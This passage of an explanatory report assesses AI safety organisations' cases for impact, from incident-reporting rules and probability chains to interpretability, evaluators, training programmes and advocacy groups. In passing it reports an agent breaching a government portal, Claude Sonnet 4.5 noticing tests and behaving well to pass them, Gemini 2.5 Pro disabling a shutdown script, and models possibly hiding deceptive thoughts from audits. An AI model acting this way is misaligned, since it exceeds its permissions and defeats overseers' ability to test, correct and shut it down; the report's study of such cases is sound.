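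Companies comply in substance when they promptly report what the rule is meant to catch, in enough detail for someone to find the cause. Their record is poor when they have no clear duty to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Where a duty exists, companies' compliance has been mixed. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In California, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated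 California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

A company can also comply fully with a reporting law and report nothing, if the law's definition of an incident is narrow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A state official said that the Hugging Face hack, the most serious incident disclosed so far, "did not meet the threshold". The institute's draft would cover it, but California's history suggests that Congress might not pass the draft as written. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which lacked the earlier bill's mandatory audits, according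 to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The third claim, that reports avert catastrophe, rests on analogy. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) credits incident monitoring with safety gains in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. The best-known model, described in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is a system in which NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the US aviation regulator. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, gives the reasoning behind such systems: a disaster usually follows many near misses with the same causes, and witnesses to those near misses can describe conditions that everyone would otherwise forget.

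The main reason for doubt also comes from hospitals. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* observes that reporting systems often have little effect on practice, and cites an earlier study in which only 3 per cent of processed reports included written advice on preventing a recurrence. Learning from incidents is also harder in AI. Aviation had thousands of broadly similar flights to learn from, but next year's AI model may fail in ways that this year's could not. The institute's 10 per cent is therefore a fairly generous guess.

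Nobody can measure the 1 per cent either. It should be the chance of catastrophe that remains after everyone else's efforts to prevent it, because the institute can't take credit for averting a catastrophe that another safeguard would have stopped.

### Multiplying the steps

Multiplying the increase in the chance of adoption by the chance of compliance gives 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The institute therefore has a 7.5 per cent chance of bringing about a rule that companies follow in substance. Multiplying by 0.1 gives a 0.75 per cent chance that it averts the catastrophe if one is coming. Multiplying by 0.01 gives the reduction in the probability of catastrophe:

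0.15 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000075

That is a reduction of 75 in a million for the whole campaign, or 75 micro-dooms in the unit that some funders use to compare projects. If Congress takes three years to act, the institute will have spent $6 million on the campaign.

All four figures are known much less precisely than this suggests. The table gives a plausible range for each and the results of varying it across that range while holding the others fixed.

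| Step | Central figure | Range | Reduction in risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's addition to the chance of adoption | 0.15 | 0.05–0.30 | 25 to 150 |
| Companies comply in substance | 0.5 | 0.25–0.75 | 38 to 113 |
| Reports avert the catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.03–0.3 | 23 to 225 |
| Chance of catastrophe otherwise | 0.01 | 0.003–0.03 | 23 to 225 |
| All four together | 0.000075 | | 1.1 to 2,025 |

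The product is about 0.0000011 with every figure at the bottom of its range and about 0.0020, or 1,800 times as much, with every figure at the top. The institute is probably a waste of money if the lowest estimate is right, and may be among the best things a donor could fund if the highest is.

The full spread requires all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose instead that the institute is 90 per cent confident in each range, that each guess is as likely to be too high as too low by any given factor, and that the errors are unrelated. The combined range is then about 50-fold, from roughly 7 to 330 in a million. The right width is probably between the two, since people who are too hopeful about Congress are often too hopeful about companies as well.

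The last two figures have the widest ranges, a factor of ten each. The institute cannot narrow the range for the chance of catastrophe, and a funder comparing projects aimed at the same catastrophe would use the same figure for all of them. The effect of the reports is therefore the step that matters most. The case should mainly explain why reports would prevent a catastrophe, though an institute staffed by policy experts will be tempted to focus on adoption, which it understands.

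### What the institute could learn within a year

The institute could test three of its four figures by the end of 2027, if it decides beforehand which results would change them.

One test is whether a member of Congress has introduced the rule with the near-miss clause intact. If nobody has, the institute might cut its estimate of the chance of adoption with its help from 20 to 8 per cent, which reduces the result from 75 to 15 in a million. Good news can lower the estimate too. If a committee writes a similar rule before the institute has briefed anyone, the chance of adoption without the institute was higher than 5 per cent. If it was 15 per cent, the institute adds five percentage points and the result is 25 in a million.

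California will provide evidence on compliance. Its Office of Emergency Services already runs a portal where developers and the public can file confidential reports, and from 2027 the state must publish anonymised annual summaries, according to ObjectSecurity's *CA SB 53*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI policies, has useful checks for a reporting system: whether an official channel exists, whether the law requires reports, whether they cover near misses, whether agencies share them, and whether officials have published records of incidents they handled. A government can pass the first four by writing rules, but only the published records show that anyone is using the system. If newspapers report incidents throughout the year and California's first summary contains almost none, the institute should work out whether companies are disobeying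 the law or the law's definition is too narrow. If companies are disobeying, the institute's 50 per cent is too high. If the definition is too narrow, the institute's own wording matters even more than it thought.

The institute could test the effect of reports by taking 20 incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 and checking whether each one led any other company to change a safeguard. If none did, the institute should lower its estimate to 3 per cent, the bottom of the range, and consider working on investigations instead. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a starting point for that work, argues that current rules don't reliably get incidents investigated or used to improve safety. It recommends independent investigations of serious cases and follow-up to check that developers have made the fixes.

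### Counterfactuals and steps that move together

The simplest mistake is ignoring what would have happened anyway. If the institute multiplied by the full 20 per cent chance of adoption, it would claim 100 in a million, a third more than it should. SSIR's *Six Theory of Change Pitfalls to Avoid* recommends building the expected actions of regulators and similar organisations into the theory, which here means asking who else is drafting a reporting rule.

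Campaigns often change only the date a rule passes. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". Suppose the institute's 15 points consist entirely of cases in which Congress would have passed the rule two years later anyway. If the 1 per cent risk is spread evenly over ten years, only 0.2 per cent falls in those two years, and the result drops to 15 in a million.

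A subtler mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and a world in which Congress has passed the rule may differ from the present one. If industry agreed to the rule only after weakening it, the probability of compliance in substance is below 50 per cent. But if Congress acted because a frightening incident changed people's minds, companies may comply more readily, and the catastrophe was probably more likely to begin with.

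The effect can be large. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In an alarmed one, the institute adds 25 percentage points to the chance of adoption, compliance is 70 per cent, reports avert catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and the risk is 1.8 per cent. In a calm one, the figures are 5 points, 30 per cent, 5 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The averages match the institute's original figures, but the risk falls by about 473 in a million in the alarmed future and 1.5 in a million in the calm one. The average reduction is 237 in a million, more than three times the original answer. Nearly all the institute's value would come from being ready when a crisis arrives, which might lead it to spend its money differently.

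### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's method then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74 per cent.

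In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that nobody should estimate probabilities this way. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier ones, or they don't update enough when they try. They also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

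The institute's case shows how easily this happens. A sceptic could split "companies comply in substance" into five steps: staff notice the incident, recognise that the rule covers it, get the lawyers' approval, file on time and include the important details. If each step is given a 70 per cent chance, which sounds fair or even generous, the product is 17 per cent instead of 50. The result then falls from 75 to 25 in a million, although the sceptic has learned nothing new about any company. Each step would need a probability of about 87 per cent for the product to be 50 per cent.

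In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, which ranged from 16 to 95 per cent. They concluded that there was a 0.4 per cent chance of AI being able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and said they had checked for alternative paths and used conditional probabilities. Nobody can score the forecast yet, but AI's progress since 2023 makes some of the early figures look low, such as 60 per cent for inventing the necessary algorithms, so knowing about the fallacy may not be enough to avoid it.

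Yudkowsky's advice never to multiply stages goes too far, though. He had also ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones. He added that people routinely use the method to predict how many potential customers will end up buying, and that in his experience it does much better for that purpose than a single overall guess. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Yudkowsky's two examples of failure are too few to show that the method usually fails.

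Outsiders still need the steps to check the estimate. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Nailing the basics* (2023) advises splitting a step wherever something important could go wrong inside it, and gives the example of a theory of change with one box that reads "government introduces and enforces regulation". To follow that advice and still guard against Yudkowsky's problem, the institute could write down its overall estimate of the probability that companies will comply before multiplying the probabilities of the smaller steps. If their product is a third of the overall estimate, the institute should work out which number is wrong before publishing either.

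### Other routes, and harm

A chain of multiplied steps counts only one route to success. The institute's draft might also help if Congress ignores it. Suppose it creates a 10 per cent chance that companies adopt the draft voluntarily when they otherwise wouldn't have, and that voluntary reporting works in substance 30 per cent of the time. This route adds up to 30 in a million. Reports could also help over a longer period. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for better laws later, so a reporting rule could be worthwhile even if no single report averts any harm.

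The institute's chain also cannot produce a negative number, so it will never show that a project does harm. The institute could do harm if a modest reporting rule replaced something stronger. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, Newsom's office answered by pointing to SB 53. If the institute's campaign had a 5 per cent chance of displacing a tougher law, and that law would have averted the catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, the expected harm would be 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.01, or 75 in a million, which cancels the entire benefit. The 5 and 15 per cent figures are also invented, but they are no less plausible than the institute's own, and a case that leaves out displacement implicitly sets its probability at zero.

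### Plans that nobody updates

Even a well-reasoned theory of change may have little effect on what an organisation does. Charity Entrepreneurship lists "set and forget" as a common mistake, in which an organisation writes its theory early on and then never consults or revises it. Charity Entrepreneurship admits that its own website had no theory of change until it published this advice, although it taught the subject to new charities.

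A reader of one AI safety group's published plan made the same complaint and added two others: such plans seldom say who will do what by when, and the last stages of this one depended on a single channel with no backup. The reader suggested a critical path plan, like those NASA used for the Apollo programme. It lists each task with its duration and the tasks that must come before it, to show which delays will postpone the final result.

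Adding dates would lower the institute's estimate. Suppose it starts work in January 2027, finds a sponsor that autumn and wins a vote in 2028. After a year or so of rule-making, useful reports begin to arrive in January 2030, so three of the ten years pass without protection. If the risk is spread evenly, the result falls from 75 to about 53 in a million. If most of the risk lies in the next few years, it falls much further. The institute might therefore spend its first year on a voluntary agreement among companies, which could start sooner and would give it a second route if Congress refuses.

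### A checklist for any published case

Few published cases will include answers to all of these questions, and many won't include any probabilities. The questions still apply to a case written entirely in words.

1. Does the chain continue to the result that matters, or does it stop at a report, a trained person or a new law?
2. Who has to act at each step, and why would they?
3. What is the evidence for each step, and did anyone outside the organisation produce it?
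4. Which step is the weakest, and does the case spend most of its space there?
5. What would happen without the organisation, including a few years later?
6. Does each step assume that the earlier ones have happened, and could one event change several of them at once?
7. If the case multiplies probabilities, does the product agree with an overall estimate made separately?
8. Would the project still be worth funding if the most doubtful figure were three times lower?
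9. What other routes lead to the same result, and how might the project make things worse?
10. When should each step happen, and does that leave enough time to matter?
11. What could the organisation observe within a year that would make it change course or stop?
12. When did it last revise the case, and what did it change?

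## How do the cases of researchers, evaluators, policy groups and training programmes differ?

Most AI safety organisations can't lower the risk of catastrophe by themselves. They produce something that somebody else has to use, such as a method, a measurement or a trained researcher. Their cases for impact differ mainly in who uses it. In nearly all of them, the evidence is fairly good for the steps up to the handover but weak for what happens afterwards.

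| Kind of work | What it produces | Who must act on it | Weakest step | Best evidence on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Ways to understand or control AI models | AI developers | Developers use the method on their best models and change something as a result | Experiments, and a few uses in testing before release |
| Evaluation | Measurements and audits | Developers, governments, the public | A bad result makes someone slow down or add safeguards | Company policies that tie safeguards to measurements |
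| Governance research | Advice, and people able to give it | Officials and company leaders | The advice changes a decision | Where the researchers go on to work |
| Training | Researchers | Trainees and their employers | The work lowers risk and would not have happened anyway | Alumni careers and surveys |
| Advocacy | Briefings, protests, public statements | Legislators, then other governments | Support turns into binding law and a treaty | Signatures, debates, draft amendments |

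### A research group: Timaeus

Timaeus is a research nonprofit whose mission is to make "breakthrough scientific progress on AI safety". It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that connects what a model learns to the geometry of its possible internal settings. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI to the steam engine, which needed a science behind it before engineers could prevent disasters.

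The case is roughly that, as a neural network trains, structures form inside it and leave traces that the mathematics can detect. Researchers would learn to read those traces well enough to tell when a dangerous ability or a bad goal is forming. An AI developer would then change or stop the training before the problem sets in. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of the field, gives much the same account.

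Timaeus has handled its early steps well by publishing its doubts and then returning to them, which few organisations do. In February 2024 it named its main uncertainties, including whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities in large enough models and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic ones. A year later it reported techniques that worked on models with billions of parameters and a series of papers verifying key predictions. It said these results eliminated its main concerns about tractability.

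But these results only show that the measurement is possible, not that it would reveal a bad goal or that a company in a hurry to release a model would act on the finding. Timaeus seems aware of this gap, since it planned to spend 2025 on techniques that could affect the safety of current and near-future frontier models. A donor could ask which developers have tried the techniques and what they did differently afterwards.

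### The dispute over interpretability

Timaeus works partly on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside AI models. The best-known branch of interpretability, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a model's behaviour by reverse-engineering its parts. Researchers in this field have publicly debated their theory of change since 2022 and have changed course partly as a result.

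*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for why interpretability research might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, wrote the post in one to three hours. Some of the arguments are technical. Researchers might catch a deceptive model before release, correct one during training, or predict what future systems will do. Others depend on how institutions use the research. Regulators could demand inspections, or rival companies could trust each other more if each could look inside the other's models. In one entry, Nanda asks whether the field needs a theory of impact at all, since it is hard to see how understanding these systems could fail to help.

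A small discussion group rated the list. Speeding up other safety research came first, detecting deception second, auditing a finished model third, and trust between rivals last. Auditing was the most controversial of the highly rated entries.

In the comments on Nanda's longlist, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that an audit doesn't help if it finds that the model is safe, because the model would have been safe without it. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, the careful developer holds it back, but a less careful one releases something similar. The audit therefore helps only if the result convinces other people and they make good use of the delay. Shah preferred to use interpretability during training, where it might remove the problem. A year later he added that he had undersold auditing, because rivals who know that a company audits its models deeply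 may feel less pressure to race it. The discussion group had instead argued mostly about whether auditing would work. Nanda thought it could catch even a sophisticated deceiver, because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented internally and so wouldn't know how to hide them. Others thought that a model expecting a scan might learn to avoid deceptive thoughts, and that the tools would do more good during training, by steering the model away from deception.

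Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) rejected most of Nanda's list. Its most damaging objection was that almost anything one might want to do with interpretability is easier without it. Segerie argued that people checked whether a model was misaligned by talking to it and watching what it did, and that they could predict the next generation of models better by reading new papers. Interpretability, on this account, had mostly explained surprising behaviour after somebody else had found it.

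Researchers cared most about using interpretability to detect deception, but Segerie thought this was out of reach. He cited Evan Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the highest two offered any help against deceptive models, and he thought the field had reached level 2. He also doubted that researchers could find danger by listing everything a model represents and searching the list, because a component that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns.

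He also worried that insights into how models work might help companies build stronger ones, and that the field was absorbing too many newcomers. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were about interpretability. He wanted more of these newcomers to work on governance, on demonstrations of danger, and on keeping AI systems' reasoning in plain English so that humans could read it.

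Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with the replies from Shah and Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo thought Segerie was reasoning about new science in the wrong way, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Nanda kept changing his mind about how much to think about theories of impact from day to day, but he preferred having several in mind to working backwards from a single fragile one.

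Ngo's reply is a good reason for a funder to support some research without a clear route to impact, but it is much less helpful for choosing which projects to support, because the supporters of every such project can make the same argument.

In late 2025 Nanda's team, by then at Google DeepMind, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from the ambition of completely reverse-engineering models. It would now pick problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

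Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into components that people might be able to name. The team had spent much of 2024 on this tool. Researchers kept improving its standard scores without knowing what a better score meant. The team learned more by trying the tool on concrete tasks. It had predicted, for instance, that detectors built from these components would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The tool did prove useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

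The other part was a success at Anthropic, where interpretability partly repaired alignment tests that had stopped working. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to zero because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The path from research to impact was short because the developer needed working tests to decide whether to release the model.

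Segerie's 2023 doubts about interpretability have held up fairly well. He couldn't see how anyone would use it to audit a leading model, and someone since has. But the technique that worked was a simple one, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of effort. In another of the team's examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that two instructions had confused it. After they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need to look inside the model, as Segerie would have predicted.

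Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo wrote that thinking about theories of change and personal impact steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people believe such work can reduce the risk substantially. The team conceded that an objection like Ngo's might be right and that its own members disagreed about it, but it still thought the field did too much curiosity-driven research because researchers enjoy it most.

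*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that the measurements crowd out understanding. It argues that interpretability costs more than testing a model from outside, and that if both are judged by the same score, only the interpretability work that scores higher than outside testing will survive. The DeepMind team acknowledges a version of this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model explicitly plans to lie. Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

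In 2026, the pragmatic case is the easiest for a funder to check. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) summarises it as using existing skills to build monitoring and control tools with immediate, measurable effects. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Nanda's hopes for the field have also become more modest. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2025, he suggested that recognising 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help if developers combined this with other techniques. Nobody knows whether methods that pass today's proxy tasks will work on a much more capable model that is trying to defeat them.

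### Evaluators and their audiences

METR is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It publishes evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". "The world" is too broad to show who would need to act on this evidence, but METR elsewhere names the public, governments and companies as its audience, and each would have to do something different.

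A forum commenter who has followed METR throughout its existence gives a more specific account. If politicians become much more willing to act, METR can help them act sensibly. It can review companies' safeguards and find problems they missed. It can also make it more likely that companies disclose alarming incidents and that someone analyses them properly. The commenter wanted METR to be boring and neutral, and to explain rather than persuade.

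METR's best evidence that anyone acts on its work is a policy it helped design, under which a developer adds safeguards as measured capabilities rise. Many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea. Most research groups can't show this step towards impact, but companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. A release that a company delayed because of a measurement would be stronger evidence.

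Neutral evidence also reaches people whom the evaluator never meant to help. METR's best-known result is a graph of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured in human working time. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay, is by someone who built one of the tasks in METR's test suite and came to regret that kind of work. It cites a January 2026 article in which two partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm, used the graph to argue that long-running agents were the "one exponential curve to bet on". The writer thinks the graph works like Moore's law, which set the pace of the chip industry partly because everyone invested to keep up with it.

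That may be true, but the evidence is a handful of articles, and investors had many other reasons to be excited about AI. A commenter pointed out that METR published the graph in March 2025, too late to have influenced the models already on it, and that forecasters worried about safety had also relied on it. The essay is more persuasive when it compares kinds of measurement. A test of how easily humans can monitor a model implies that developers should make models easier to monitor, whereas a test of general ability doesn't imply that anyone should do anything in particular. The writer thinks nearly all of METR's other work is helpful. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) shows that it was already planning to assess how much risk the whole industry poses from loss of control, which would inform decisions more directly than a graph of abilities does.

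METR's independence is part of its case too. It uses free computing credits from AI companies but takes no money from them. It also can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including the donations expected from Anthropic's staff.

Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, makes a more limited claim about its impact. Its *Making sense of AI* says that the organisation wants decisions about the technology to rest on the best available data, and that it is "neutral to any specific agenda". *Our funding* says it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially in government. But it does not promise that better-informed decisions will be safer, so a donor who cares mainly about catastrophe has to supply that step. A reader of *Announcing Epoch* raised this problem when the organisation launched in 2022, noting that *The Economist* had featured its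 research under the title "The blessings of scale", which was more likely to excite people about building bigger models than to worry them.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, offers the most detailed chain of the three. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) separates five kinds of audit and gives each its own route to impact. Tests of a finished system, for example, could find risks directly, give governments a reason to act, and let researchers improve their methods over many attempts instead of one. Apollo also said at its launch that its research could be useful even if no leading company ever let it audit a model. According to Apollo's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*, its governance team now turns the findings into policies that industry and governments could adopt.

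Many attempts help only if the developer learns from each one. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Nanda's list, noted that a company whose model fails an audit can't just keep trying, like someone tossing a coin until it lands heads. Unless the company understands what went wrong, the next model will probably fail too, or pass for the wrong reason, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did at first.

### Governance research

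GovAI is a research centre that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, set out its original case unusually frankly in a 2020 paper, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. Dafoe thought most of the value of governance research lay outside the papers it produced. Nobody could say in 2020 which decisions about AI would matter most or who would make them, so he favoured building up things that would be useful whenever those decisions came, such as expertise, a shared understanding of the risks, and advisers whom decision-makers already trusted.

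This case allows for uncertainty and fits how advice often works. An official with a week to draft a rule is more likely to ring someone they know than to read a literature review. But the case is hard to test, because a group can always say that the important decision has not arrived yet. Dafoe himself later joined Google DeepMind, where people make important decisions about AI. It is also hard to judge from outside whether his move made the company more careful or mainly lent it credibility.

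Some of GovAI's recent papers have a more direct route to impact. In its proposals on incident reporting, GovAI recommends additions to existing rules, and a reader can check later whether lawmakers made them. The weak step is then showing that GovAI caused the change, since other groups make similar proposals and officials may have had the same idea.

A governance group could make Dafoe's argument easier to check by listing, say, five decisions it expects within the next two years and who will make them. Afterwards it could report which ones came up, whether anyone asked for its advice, and whether it had anything useful to say.

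### Training programmes

MATS says it expands the supply of AI safety researchers by enabling people to join existing organisations, found new ones or work independently. It pairs them with experienced mentors for about three months, pays them and funds their computing. According to MATS (2026), it is moving to three cohorts a year, and in autumn 2026 it added a track for people who want to found organisations or bring others into the field.

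MATS reports that it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, that they have co-written more than 160 papers, and that about 80 per cent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Around 10 per cent have co-founded an organisation or research team, such as Apollo Research or Timaeus.

The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of MATS's contribution, because people who win a place on a competitive AI safety fellowship are already likely to end up in AI safety. To measure its contribution, MATS would need a comparison group, like the one in the San Diego job-training scheme. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a reasonable choice, though some will have joined other programmes.

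MATS assesses its impact mostly by surveying its alumni. In a 2024 survey, 10 per cent of respondents thought the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14 per cent by one to six months. *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis of a later survey with 106 usable responses, warns that satisfied alumni are more likely to reply, and treats the answers as an upper bound on MATS's impact. Alumni most often credited the programme with professional connections and a stronger CV, and less often with skills.

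That finding deserves more attention than the 80 per cent, because if MATS mainly helps people get hired, part of its effect may be to change who gets a job rather than how many people do the work. MATS would still be valuable if employers were leaving posts empty for lack of good candidates, or if it helped them choose better candidates, but showing this would require evidence about employers.

Alumni who found organisations may matter more than all the other alumni of a training programme combined, because one organisation like Apollo could justify a great many fellowships that made no difference. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn is also a MATS mentor, so he may favour the programme, but he is better placed than anyone to know.

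Even a trainee who would never otherwise have entered the field lowers the risk only if their research does. Disputes about whether that research is useful therefore also affect the case for the training programme. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS decided to move its portfolio away from "such a large interpretability dominance", a few months after Segerie had complained about the same thing.

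### Advocacy groups

ControlAI campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence, then informing everyone involved in the democratic process and persuading them to take a stance. According to ControlAI (2026), lawmakers and the public are largely unaware that AI could cause human extinction. The group expects that once enough of them understand this, governments will treat superintelligence as a threat to national security, ban its development at home, and form a coalition that can enforce a ban abroad with inspections and sanctions, as they do with nuclear weapons.

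ControlAI's case is the clearest here about who must act, and the group has reached many of those people. With fewer than 15 staff, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. About half of the UK lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign.

UK parliamentarians have supported something narrower than ControlAI's theory of change needs. The statement they sign warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI, but it doesn't ask for a ban. A member of Parliament could sign it in good faith and still vote against every later step in the theory.

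There is some evidence for the next step. In March 2026, 11 MPs backed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. As of May, the House of Commons had not considered it. lgonza and a co-author (2026) found in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that ControlAI had signed up parliamentarians unusually quickly for a UK campaign, but accepted that nobody yet knows whether the support will become policy. They disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. ControlAI writes that it has "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly works, but what it has shown so far is that briefings win signatures and can start debates.

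PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants a worldwide pause in frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to a pause. Governments could agree a treaty, as they did to ban blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Or one of the few companies on which the chip supply depends, such as Nvidia or the Dutch machine-maker ASML, could stop, which would halt the industry. PauseAI hopes to bring about a pause through protests, amateur lobbying and public information.

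A second route is a strength, but both routes face the obstacle PauseAI puts first, which is that companies and countries want to win the race. Its precedents are also easier cases. Manufacturers could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals with substitutes, which nobody has for advanced AI, and few armies depended on blinding lasers.

In February 2026 PauseAI UK helped to organise what it calls the largest protest ever held purely about the risks of AI, with around 300 marchers. In a comment on *One Year of PauseAI UK*, a reader estimated a 0.5 per cent chance of progressing from there to a march of a million people and a government response, by multiplying rough probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 for three steps. The reader noted that this left out whether such a march would have happened without PauseAI, and whether the UK could lead other countries to a treaty.

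The calculation is fragile for the usual reasons, and it covers only one route to impact. PauseAI also argues to funders that a social movement makes other groups' policy work more likely to succeed. If so, 300 marchers might matter a little, even if there are never a million, by making a modest safety law look like the moderate option. PauseAI would need different evidence for this claim, such as statements from politicians or policy groups that public pressure helped them.

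### How many organisations publish a case?

There seems to be no proper count of how many research organisations make theory of change diagrams. In 2021 Michael Aird, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, asked publicly whether those in and around effective altruism do, and whether they should. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.) Five years later, donors still have to look up organisations one at a time for most of what they can learn.

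A writer trying to compare charities for Manifund found 13 nonprofits working on the safety of superintelligent systems, six of which were publicly asking for donations. The writer had to classify them from whatever was easy to find online. Redwood Research focuses on nearer-term systems, but the writer included it because it had published several accounts of how its work might help with superintelligence. The writer wished more organisations would publish such accounts.

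Among the organisations in this section, the two advocacy groups publish the most complete theories of change, linking their staff's daily work to an international ban. They have to explain their plans because they need the public to take part. METR and Epoch AI publish missions from which a reader can reconstruct most of a case for impact, though the clearest list of METR's routes to impact is in a forum comment. Researchers often leave it to others to explain how their work could have an impact. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, for example, gives a short theory of change for each research agenda it covers.

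Some researchers may not have a case to publish. One reader of Nanda's list had long felt that interpretability must help somehow, but admitted to having had "a surprisingly hard time" spelling out how. *Impact stories for model internals*, the write-up of a 2023 workshop, describes an exercise for researchers who were already excited about studying the insides of models. The exercise was designed to help them work out what they were aiming for and why.

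## How does a funder examine a single proposal?

An organisation that has never published a theory of change usually has to write one when it applies for a grant. The invented policy institute described earlier wants Congress to adopt a rule on reporting AI incidents. Until 25 January 2026, it could have applied to Coefficient Giving's open call for AI governance projects, which listed incident reporting as an example of the work it covered.

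### From a one-hour form to an investigation

Applicants began with an expression of interest, which, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, should take no more than an hour for anyone who already had a plan. The funder aimed to answer most people within a week, usually without feedback. It typically asked successful applicants for a full proposal, which took another two to six hours. If that also went well, the applicant met the grant investigator who would examine its case, and they could revise the plan and settle the budget together. The institute would have spent at most about seven hours on forms before that meeting.

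Coefficient Giving published six criteria. The last column of the table applies them to the institute.

| Criterion | What Coefficient Giving asked | What the institute would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Is there a plausible strategy for making an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, and does it justify the planned activities? | Why reports of near misses would prevent a catastrophe |
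| Track record | Has the applicant run similar projects well, or shown other signs of promise? | Rules its staff have drafted or changed before |
| Strategic judgment | Does the applicant decide well under uncertainty or time pressure, reason openly, and care about the size of a problem? | That it knows which of its steps is weakest |
| Project risks | Has the applicant seen the main ways the project could fail or do harm, and put them in order of importance? | How it would avoid displacing a stronger law |
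| Cost-effectiveness | Is the budget reasonable for the work, counting any costs to other people? | Why drafting and persuasion need $2 million a year |
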